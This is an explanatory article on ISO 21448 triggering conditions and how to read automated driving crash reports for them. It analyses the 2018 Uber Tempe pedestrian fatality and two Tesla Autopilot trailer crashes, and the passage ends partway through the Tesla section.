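# Perception triggering conditions behind documented automated driving crashes

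## What is a triggering condition, and how is a crash report read for one?

A triggering condition is a specific feature of a driving scene that exposes a weakness in a vehicle's automated driving functions and so contributes to dangerous behaviour, even though no part of the vehicle has broken. It can be a white trailer across the road under a bright sky, a worn lane line, a low sun, or an umbrella that hides a pedestrian's head. The term comes from ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles. Engineers mostly use it before anything has gone wrong, when listing scenes that a new system might handle badly. It is equally useful for explaining crashes in which the sensors, the computer and the brakes all worked as built.

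### Hazards without a fault

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers failures, such as a dead sensor or a bug that makes the car do something its designers did not intend. It is based on the assumption that the intended behavior is safe. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where that assumption does not hold. For example, a camera can work perfectly while the software processing its images cannot distinguish a trailer from the sky. The standard calls such weaknesses functional insufficiencies and defines "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from them.

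The standard's first edition appeared in June 2022. It replaced a 2019 specification and widened the scope to all levels of driving automation. The British catalogue entry, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), lists it as current but under review. ISO (2022) covers emergency braking systems, remote assistance that can lead to a hazard, and misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse of the system.

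A functional insufficiency is either a gap in what the developers specified or a limit in how well the system performs. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, apply the standard to a motorway driving system and give examples of both. An incomplete specification of the following distance is an insufficiency of specification, because the car may meet it and still drive too close to the one in front. A front radar with too short a range, or a computer too slow for its calculations, is a performance insufficiency.

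Whether an insufficiency counts as one of performance or specification depends partly on point of view. Conrad and Schildbach classify a radar's limited range as a performance insufficiency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, classify a detection range poorly chosen for the roads in question as a specification insufficiency. Both could be right about the same sensor, and an outsider who has never seen the specification can seldom tell. The distinction between functional insufficiencies and ordinary faults is also partly a convention. ISO concedes that the former could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because the remedies differ.

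The triggering condition activates the insufficiency. In Conrad and Schildbach's simplified wording of the standard, it is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) points out that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", and takes it to mean the concrete movement of the vehicle. This is the practical reading for crash files, where hazardous behaviour could be braking late, failing to brake or swerving.

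In Conrad and Schildbach's simplest example, a car has lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, but its radar's field of view is too narrow for bends. The car detects slower traffic in time on a straight road. On a curve, a slower car in the same lane is outside the radar's view, so the radar detects it late, the system brakes late, and the two cars collide. The narrow field of view is the functional insufficiency, the slower car on the curve is the triggering condition, and the late braking is the hazardous behaviour.

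Neither the bend nor the slower car would have been enough alone. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a triggering condition as the object the system missed combined with whatever made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. They also require a triggering condition to affect what the system takes in, which is a useful test when reading a crash report. A slippery road can turn late braking into a collision, but it does not change the camera's picture of the obstacle, so it cannot explain why the camera missed it. Even a feature that does change the picture, as an obstacle's colour always does, may have played no part in a particular miss, so that link needs its own evidence.

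### From sensor to brake

Automated vehicles perceive their surroundings mostly through cameras, radar and lidar. A camera records incoming light, so its image depends on the brightness and contrast of the scene, and a single camera has to infer distance from that image. Lidar sends out laser light and measures the reflections to produce a cloud of points with known positions. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) lists its weaknesses: rain and dust interfere with the beam, dark or dull surfaces reflect little of it, and small objects can fall between measurement points. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from their return time and closing speed from their shift in frequency, but it captures an object's shape only coarsely.

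Software turns these measurements into a decision in several steps. It first detects an object, then classifies it, for example as a vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. It tracks the object by linking detections over time, which yields its speed and direction, and then predicts its path. A planner chooses a path and speed for the car, and controllers carry them out through the steering, motor and brakes.

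In Conrad and Schildbach's motorway system, the planner receives a new list of objects every 50 milliseconds. The list gives each object's category, position, speed and heading, and a forecast for the next six seconds. The planner can treat all of this as correct, and a planner that does so will plan as if any object missing from the list were not there.

Misclassifying an object can be as harmful as failing to detect it. Xing and colleagues tested a self-driving road sweeper that used a camera to recognise pedestrians and lidar to find obstacles and kerbs, without combining the two. The camera failed to recognise a person on a skateboard, a person squatting by the road, and a person whose legs were behind traffic barrels. The lidar detected something in each case, but the system classified it as a static obstacle, so the sweeper tried to steer around the person instead of stopping to wait.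 A person who walked on could have ended up in its path.

The duration of an error also matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a single missed frame is usually harmless because the car can brake harder a moment later, but it cannot make up for a lasting miss. As a rough example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) that brakes at *a* = 6 m/s² needs *v*²/2*a* = 900/12 = 75 metres to stop. Suppose its sensors could first detect a stopped lorry at 150 metres. The car then has a margin of 75 metres, which is 2.5 seconds, or 50 updates at one every 50 milliseconds. Missing one update uses up 1.5 metres of that margin. Missing all 50 uses up the whole margin, and each further miss makes the impact faster. A finding that the system did not see an object is therefore incomplete without the duration of the miss and the distance at which it happened.

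This division into steps fits older systems better than some new ones. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports that the next version of Tesla's driving software couples prediction and control more tightly and uses a much larger neural network. Investigators have a harder time locating an error when a system records fewer separate outputs between the camera and the brake.

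### Who is supposed to catch the error

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The important distinction for crash analysis is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the system continuously assists with steering and speed while the driver remains fully responsible, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 despite its name. Here, "driver-assistance system" means a Level 2 system.

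An automated driving system, or ADS, covers Levels 3 to 5 and does the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developers designed it for. Conrad and Schildbach's ODD, for instance, is the German motorway at up to 130 km/h, with no pedestrians or bicycles. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, use an ADS. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that the definition of "safe" has to include keeping the vehicle inside its ODD. Under that definition, any ADS crash also raises the question of whether the vehicle should have been driving there.

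When the flow of information to Conrad and Schildbach's planner breaks down, the system hands over to the driver at automation Levels 1 to 3, but must bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself at Levels 4 and 5. Either kind of system can have other safeguards, such as a camera that monitors the driver's attention, a safety driver in a test vehicle, or automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision.

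A safeguard can have a triggering condition of its own. In an example from the ISO standard, a Level 2 car has a driver-monitoring camera. One condition in the scene disrupts the car's sensing, and the car takes a wrong path. A second condition disrupts the monitoring camera, which then fails to detect that the driver is not watching. Harm occurs only if both conditions are present and the driver is inattentive, so under the standard, naming any one of these as the cause of a crash leaves out most of the explanation.

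### Five questions for a crash file

Developers start from the condition and ask what the vehicle will do. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how they define the ODD, identify triggering conditions, combine each with a driving situation to make a test, and judge the vehicle's response. Someone reading a crash report already knows the outcome and has to work out what led to it. They can do most of this by asking five questions in order.

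1. Which feature of the scene could have made the system's task hard?
2. Which step did it disturb: sensing, classification, tracking, path prediction or planning?
3. What wrong output came from that step, for example a missed object, a wrong label or a wrong forecast?
4. What did the vehicle then do?
5. Which safeguard should have caught the error, and why did it not?

One of Xing and colleagues' sweeper tests illustrates these questions. The scene feature was fallen leaves, which partly covered the camera and made its images incomplete. The resulting wrong output was a missing pedestrian. The sweeper drove on as normal and tried to go around the person, whom the lidar had registered as a static obstacle. The vehicle had no effective safeguard for monitoring whether its sensors were usable. Whether the developers could have foreseen leaves on a lens is a separate question that depends on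 what people knew before the test.

The first three questions follow a chain published by Xing and colleagues: the triggering source, the perception stage it influences, and the triggering effect. In their example, a 2016 Tesla crash, the source is a white tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky. The stage is feature extraction, in which software picks out the shapes and edges it uses to recognise an object. The effect is a false negative, a failure to recognise an object that is there. Their chain ends with this perception error, which does not hurt anybody by itself, so the fourth and fifth questions cover what happens next.

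Xing and colleagues also separate two patterns that help with the second question. In one, physical conditions degrade the raw data, as when fog dims an image. In the other, the data are good but the object is hard to recognize because it blends into the background or has an unusual outline. The two patterns call for different remedies, since a better sensor may help with fog but may do nothing when the software mistakes a pedestrian for a post.

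With most crash files, it is wiser to stop at the coarsest step that the evidence supports than to name a more precise one. In the 2016 case, the accident report, as Xing and colleagues relate it, supports the conclusion that the camera system did not recognise the trailer. That the failure occurred in "feature extraction" is their own inference, and they say elsewhere that a theoretical analysis of recognition algorithms is impractical.

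Any crash scene contains something odd, which may not have affected the vehicle. Xing and colleagues identified 87 potential triggering conditions for the sweeper by analysis and tested 20 of them on the road. Fifteen changed the vehicle's behaviour: two led to near collisions that a safety driver prevented, six to other risky behaviour, five to hesitant braking in front of pedestrians, and two to odd but harmless behaviour. The other five had no effect, although specialists had picked them as likely to cause problems. The team could tell the difference because it had first run the same vehicle against ordinary obstacles and pedestrians. A crash has no such comparison run unless an investigator goes back to the site and stages one.

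### Which evidence counts for more

Sources on a crash differ in how directly they show what the system registered. The two main US agencies are the NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls. The table ranks the usual sources from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it is good for | Where it falls short |
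|---|---|---|
| Vehicle logs | What the system detected, how it labelled it and what it commanded, moment by moment | They hold only what the maker chose to record, and outsiders seldom see them whole |
| NTSB final reports | Reconstruction from logs, the site and interviews by an independent body | They cover few crashes, and the manufacturer usually takes part in the inquiry |
| NHTSA files | Patterns across many crashes of one system | Details of single crashes can be thin, and companies can keep parts confidential |
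| Company-commissioned reports | Internal records and staff accounts that nobody else has | The company pays, and may set the questions |
| Company statements | Early information from people who hold the data | Nobody outside can check them at the time |
| Press reports | Witnesses, police accounts and dates | They depend on the other sources for anything technical |

The ranking is a rule of thumb. A preliminary NTSB report ranks well below a final one. When NTSB (2021) published early findings on a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, it warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause.

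NHTSA's records also need careful reading. After a fatal crash in Texas in May 2026, Tesla's report to the agency gave a speed of 104 mph and included the entry "Verified Engaged". This entry means that the company's own data showed a driver-assistance system in use, but it doesn't establish what the system or the driver did. Pplware's *Tesla confirma* reports that the published record withholds the crash description and software version as confidential business information. Police preliminarily attributed the crash to a medical emergency.

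That gap can make a crash easy to misread. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 on a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight on where the street ended at a junction and hit a house at more than 70 mph, where the speed limit was 30 mph. A 76-year-old woman in the house died. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). From that statement alone, the crash looks like a perception failure, with the end of the road as the triggering condition.

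Tesla disputed this within the month. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI software, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. This was weak evidence at the time because it came from the company, but on 15 July the NTSB released preliminary findings that supported it. Data the agency had recovered from the car showed that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the pedal to 100%.

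The driver's claim was accurate about the software but badly misleading about the speed. The published findings include no scene feature that disturbed the car's perception and no wrong output from any step. The analysis therefore ends at the first of the five questions, and the Katy crash does not belong among the perception cases.

*NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) presents the override as confirmed in its headline, but the NTSB called its information preliminary and left all aspects of the crash under investigation. The NTSB's page does not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. ISO 21448 counts confusion about whether a function is on or off as a possible source of hazard. No published evidence so far points to such confusion in the Katy crash, but a later finding of it would bring the crash back within the standard's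 scope, as a problem of the interface and not of perception.

### What crash cases cannot show

Agencies have limited staff and tend to investigate crashes that are severe or novel. The Associated Press counts 46 special crash investigations by NHTSA of Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance technology in the past decade, and at least one person died in more than a dozen of those crashes. Far more often, a system encounters low sun or a crossing trailer and handles it safely, and no crash report is written. Investigated crashes alone therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a system is to crash in glare.

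Calculating a crash rate requires a denominator, such as the miles driven with the system on. Without one, comparisons between companies are also distorted. Tesla accounts for the large majority of Level 2 crash reports to NHTSA, and Teslarati, a news site that follows the company closely, attributes this in part to Tesla's fleet driving far more assisted miles than its rivals' fleets.

Mileage figures alone are also inconclusive. Teslarati reports Tesla's figures as 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions for cars with FSD engaged. That is roughly seven times Tesla's estimate of about 699,000 miles for the average US car, but only 2.4 to 2.7 times the roughly 2.1 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as emergency braking. The figures are the manufacturer's own, and neither comparison fully accounts for where and when drivers turn FSD on.

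One well-documented case can establish that a mechanism exists, in which a particular scene leads a particular system to make a particular error. A second case with the same condition shows at least that the first was not a one-off.

Finally, an official probable cause differs from a triggering condition and may not mention it. The NTSB determines the probable cause of a crash to help prevent similar ones, and it can name a driver's inattention, a company's poor oversight or a badly maintained road. In ISO's example of the Level 2 car, an investigator could reasonably list the inattentive driver first and the weak monitoring second, and leave the feature of the scene that sent the car the wrong way out of the final statement. A reader would still find that feature in the report's factual chapters on the vehicle's data and the crash site.

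## Why did Uber's test vehicle not recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle?

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system and was testing it on a fixed loop of public road with one employee, the vehicle operator, in the driver's seat. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and tracked her until the car hit her. At different points it labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never a pedestrian.

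Few automated driving crashes have a better public record. Uber gave investigators the vehicle's data, including a playback of what the sensors registered, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the approach to within tenths of a second. The NTSB's companion *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software worked. Uber and Volvo each had a representative in the group that produced the companion report, and much of its account of the design comes from the companies. The system reported no sensor or software failure on the trip, so the crash falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault.

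### The last ten seconds

The car was in the right-hand through lane at about 44 mph, where the limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the driver's left to right, where there was no crosswalk. The car had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and several cameras, and the software combined data from all three types of sensor to label what it detected. The table follows the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What followed |
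|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | System treats it as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary | New label, no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | No conflict predicted |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane | No conflict predicted |
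| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary | New label, no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No conflict predicted |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, system plans a gentle slowdown |
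| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The car slowed from 44 to 40 mph for a right turn at the next junction, which the system had planned 3.6 seconds before impact. Its only response to Herzberg was a slowdown it planned 0.2 seconds before impact, and the data do not show whether that slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

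### Why the forecasts kept failing

After labelling an object, the software gave it a goal typical of its kind. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of driving along that lane. The software then used the goal and the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it) to generate several possible paths.

Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A person relabelled from "vehicle" to "other" was treated as an object that had just appeared, with only a single position on record. Green's *Death By Uber Part 2* puts Herzberg's walking speed at 6.32 feet (1.9 metres) per second. She therefore walked more than 8 metres towards and into the car's lane in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the recognition of an emergency. An unbroken record of her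 positions would have shown steady sideways movement.

A second design choice was to assign no goal to objects labelled "other" and to treat their current position as permanent. The software ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. This explains why, 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was already partly in the lane, the system planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

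The third choice is the one that reached the news. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quoted the finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More exactly, the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the street unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from someone's observed speed and direction that they would cross midblock, but only while it continuously labelled them a pedestrian.

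That third rule probably contributed less to this crash than its fame suggests. It applied to objects classified as pedestrians, and the system never classified Herzberg as one. Because of the rule, briefly classifying her correctly would not have been enough for the system to predict that she would cross.

*What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) attributes the failed forecast to the path information lost at each reclassification. Judging by the log, this explanation seems incomplete. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the system kept classifying Herzberg as a bicycle and predicting that she would travel along the left lane. She moved about 1.9 metres sideways in that second, and the system still had her path history, but its forecast did not change. The system seems to have given more weight to the assumption that a bicycle in a lane follows the lane than to the movement its sensors were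 measuring. The NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on more factors than its table lists, so this remains an inference. That second matters because it includes the last moment at which the car could have stopped within its own braking limits.

The reason the software never labelled her a pedestrian is less clear than the headlines suggested. The published record lists the labels but does not explain how the software arrived at them. One sentence in the NTSB report attributes the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk. However, the report's description of the design links crosswalks only to the goals the system assigned to objects, and its analysis chapter states that the system could identify pedestrians. A person and a bicycle side by side form a mixed outline that changes as they move, which could well have confused the classifier.

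### The second without braking

Uber had limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. According to the NTSB, the limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Uber defined an emergency as any situation in which preventing a collision would require exceeding either limit.

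When the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but got no alert when the second began. Uber said it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

If braking within the permitted limits could still prevent the collision, the system braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not use the maximum permitted braking just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

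Together, these rules left the car little chance of braking hard. An emergency was by definition a situation in which the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, and one second later the car would be about 20 metres closer. Unless the hazard had gone away or changed, the second check would have the same result as the first, as it did in Tempe, and the car would only slow gently.

The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing planned manoeuvres may be technically reasonable in a developmental system, where errors are normal. But it found that not braking once a crash had become unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

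### How early would braking have had to start?

The published limits are enough to work this out, assuming the car is travelling at 44.3 mph (19.8 m/s) and is not yet decelerating, the brakes respond instantly, and the car has to stop completely before the point of impact.

Deceleration can grow by 5 m/s² each second, so it takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s². In that time the car slows by ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s, from 19.8 to 14.9 m/s, and travels 19.8 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³/6 = 25.4 metres. It needs another 14.9²/(2 × 7) = 15.9 metres to stop. The total is 41.3 metres, which a car at a steady 19.8 m/s covers in 2.1 seconds.

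Braking therefore had to begin about 2.1 seconds before the actual time of the collision, and the stop would have taken 3.5 seconds. At that point the system classified Herzberg as a bicycle staying in the left lane. When it recognised the conflict 1.2 seconds before the collision, the car was only 20 to 22 metres from her, based on the recorded speeds. Stopping within the limits would have taken 35 to 40 metres, depending on how much allowance is made for the gentle slowing already under way.

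So recognition came too late for the car to avoid the pedestrian within Uber's braking limits, but the car itself could brake harder. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road. From 43.2 mph, a stop at that rate takes about 21 metres, which was roughly the distance that remained. Brakes need a moment to build up pressure, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

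The jerk limit mattered more than the cap on deceleration. If the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within both limits, the impact speed would have been about 30 to 36 mph instead of 39. If it could have braked at 7 m/s² immediately, the impact speed would have been about 17 to 21 mph. Removing the one-second delay and the rule against mitigation would therefore have helped Herzberg only modestly if the jerk limit had stayed in place.

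### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for switching them off. The Volvo radar and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The brake module also could not prioritise one system over the other if both sent braking commands.

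Uber disabled a finished production braking system and, in a separate decision, set its own braking rules that restricted what the replacement system could do. Later summaries often merge the two decisions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and security, says only that "emergency braking was disabled".

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, changing her speed and the angle of her crossing. The system detected at 50 metres that she was on a collision path, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. Without driver input, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, which is easier than making the full stop in the calculation above.

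The simulation assumed ideal sensor operation, which is a large assumption because Uber's system failed at recognising the pedestrian. It also assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. The NTSB's description of the production system also suggests slightly weaker performance. It says the system could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian at speeds up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. On those figures, a car arriving at 43 mph would still be travelling at 15 mph. The report does not reconcile this with the simulated impacts below 10 mph.

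Physical tests, however, support the simulation's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model and speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. There is good evidence that the factory system would have reduced the harm, but weaker evidence that it would have prevented the collision.

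### Was darkness the cause?

This explanation dates from the first days after the crash, when police released dashboard camera footage. In the footage, Herzberg emerges from near-blackness about two seconds before impact, with her shoes visible first. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* reported that Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, had cautiously speculated from the video that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided hitting Herzberg.

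Radar and lidar, two of the car's three sensor types, do not need daylight. Radar detected Herzberg at about 107 metres. Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later at roughly 100 metres, close to its stated range of just over 100 metres. Daylight would probably not have made either detection much earlier. The system had 4.4 seconds of data on her before it recognised any danger, because it misclassified her and wrongly predicted her path.

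Darkness could still have made the software's labels less stable without delaying the detection. The cameras also contributed to labelling, although every label in the NTSB's table comes from radar or lidar. The driving system's forward camera, like the dashboard camera, recorded the pedestrian only from about two seconds before impact. A clear image might have helped the software tell a person from a bicycle or a car.

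After the crash, Uber ran its September 2018 software on the recorded sensor data. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this newer version classified Herzberg correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. If so, the night-time data contained enough information to recognise her. But Uber had changed several things at once, and its engineers knew which scene the software had to handle. The result does not show that the newer version would cope with other unusual pedestrians.

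### What was the condition, and what did it expose?

The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road midblock. It was night, and darkness may have contributed to the mislabelling, but this is unproven. The car was driving within its operational design domain, which included darkness and urban roads, so Uber had chosen to test it in both.

This condition exposed one performance insufficiency, the classifier's inability to settle on the right label. The other failures look like specification insufficiencies. The system's designers had decided that a new label would erase an object's tracking history, that unknown objects would count as stationary, that pedestrians away from crosswalks would not be assigned a goal of crossing, and that the car would not brake hard only to make a crash less severe. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give close parallels for two of these decisions.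 They class an inadequate braking level as a specification insufficiency and describe a prediction error as ruling out a plausible future, such as another vehicle turning.

The unstable labels did not have to be fatal. A classifier that switches between "bicycle" and "other" still reports an object at a known position, and software that kept the earlier positions could have predicted the object's path. Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe how a run of perception errors can cause a run of prediction errors and then planning errors. In Tempe, the software did not use an object's earlier positions after its label changed, so each change caused a new prediction error. The braking rules then made the late correction nearly useless.

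The NTSB treated the classification failure as to be expected in any system still in development, and faulted Uber for not managing the risk. Uber's operator training already covered people crossing midblock, and its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### The operator

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It did not include the vehicle's perception problems in the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety risk management and operator oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak state supervision of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. According to Ryan et al., prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled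 the family's civil case out of court.

There is strong evidence that the operator was distracted. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact, shortly before the radar's first detection, and lasted about 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her log unusual events, but its data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

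The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. Even a careful driver might have missed Herzberg at first, it said, because the car was still leaving a curve. Once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, she was 243 feet away and within a driver's normal field of attention. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. It appears to have reached that deadline by subtracting the 2.1 seconds a full stop takes from the time left before impact. But a car covers less ground each second as it brakes, so the driver could have braked as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

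Green, a specialist in human perception, disputes the Tempe police finding that a driver could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet. He objects that the driver in the police test was expecting a pedestrian, and that Uber's car was only about 320 feet away by the time Herzberg reached the stand-in's position. He also argues that someone approaching from the side stays at a nearly constant angle in the driver's view, and so attracts little attention until the last half to three-quarters of a second. He applies the police's correction factors to the NTSB's figure of 350 feet and estimates that Uber's driver had about 1.25 seconds or less to react.

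The general point about test drivers is fair, but the calculation is shaky. The 350 feet is how far away Herzberg was when the radar detected her, not how far a person could see, and the NTSB found the line of sight clear from there on. Green himself calls the correction factors highly questionable. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than it appears in the video. An attentive operator would probably have had enough time, though with a smaller margin than the police test implies.

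Uber designed its braking rules on the assumption that the operator would notice a hazard without an alert and take over. According to research cited by the NTSB, people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. The system's only alert about Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before impact, after the operator had looked up.

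## Why did Teslas on Autopilot drive under crossing trailers?

In two fatal crashes in Florida, Teslas on Autopilot drove under the sides of tractor-trailers at about 70 mph. The first happened near Williston on 7 May 2016 and the second in Delray Beach on 1 March 2019. Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-keeping function called Autosteer. Investigators found no sign that either car's software had recognised anything to brake for. Tesla had designed the cars' emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, but these trucks came from the side.

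### Two crashes, three years apart

The table compares the Williston and Delray Beach crashes using two NTSB reports, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) for Williston and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* for Delray Beach.

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
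| Time and light | 4:36 pm, clear, sun high behind the car | 6:17 am, clear, 27 minutes before sunrise, no street lighting |
| Car's speed (limit) | 74 mph (65 mph) | 69 mph (55 mph) |
| Truck | Oncoming, turning left across the car's lanes | Crossing from a farm driveway on the car's right at about 11 mph |
| Road | Four lanes, divided, with junctions and driveways | Four lanes, divided, with junctions and driveways |
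| Autosteer on before impact | 6.2 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
| Driver's hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes on Autopilot | Not detected in the last 7.7 seconds |
| Warning or braking by the car | None | None |

The lower edge of each trailer was about a metre above the road, roughly level with the top of the car's bonnet, so the front of the car passed underneath and the trailer tore off the roof. The Williston car lost only about 10 mph in the impact and travelled another 910 feet (277 metres). The Delray Beach car coasted for 1,680 feet (512 metres).

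Both drivers had time to react. At Williston, the NTSB calculated that they could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other after the car came over a low crest, though the truck was not yet turning for part of that time. Investigators working for NHTSA used a similar car and truck at the site and found that the whole truck would have been in clear view for about 7.25 seconds (*Special Crash Investigations*, 2018). They estimated that the truck took at least 6.3 seconds to reach the point of impact from a standstill in the median. The truck driver said he had stopped there, but a witness following him could not tell whether he had.

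There is no equivalent sight time for Delray Beach. Security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about 4 seconds before the crash. The truck began to cross after that car had passed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

The Williston driver last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, when he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph. NHTSA's investigator could not establish what had distracted him. Early reports suggested that he was watching a film. The investigator found a laptop and a mount for it, but no portable DVD player or evidence of films.

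In the Delray Beach crash, the car's check for hands on the wheel could not have warned the driver in time. At 69 mph, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds of hands-off driving, and Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds.

### Emergency braking for traffic ahead

NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of its defect investigation after the Williston crash, says that the 2015 car braked in an emergency only if a forward camera and a radar both registered a target. The camera used a chip, supplied by Mobileye, that classified targets with the help of a large set of images of vehicle rear ends. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that set. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, but the trailer was crossing the Tesla's path.

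Requiring the two sensors to agree makes false alarms rarer. The drawback is that a miss by either one prevents braking.

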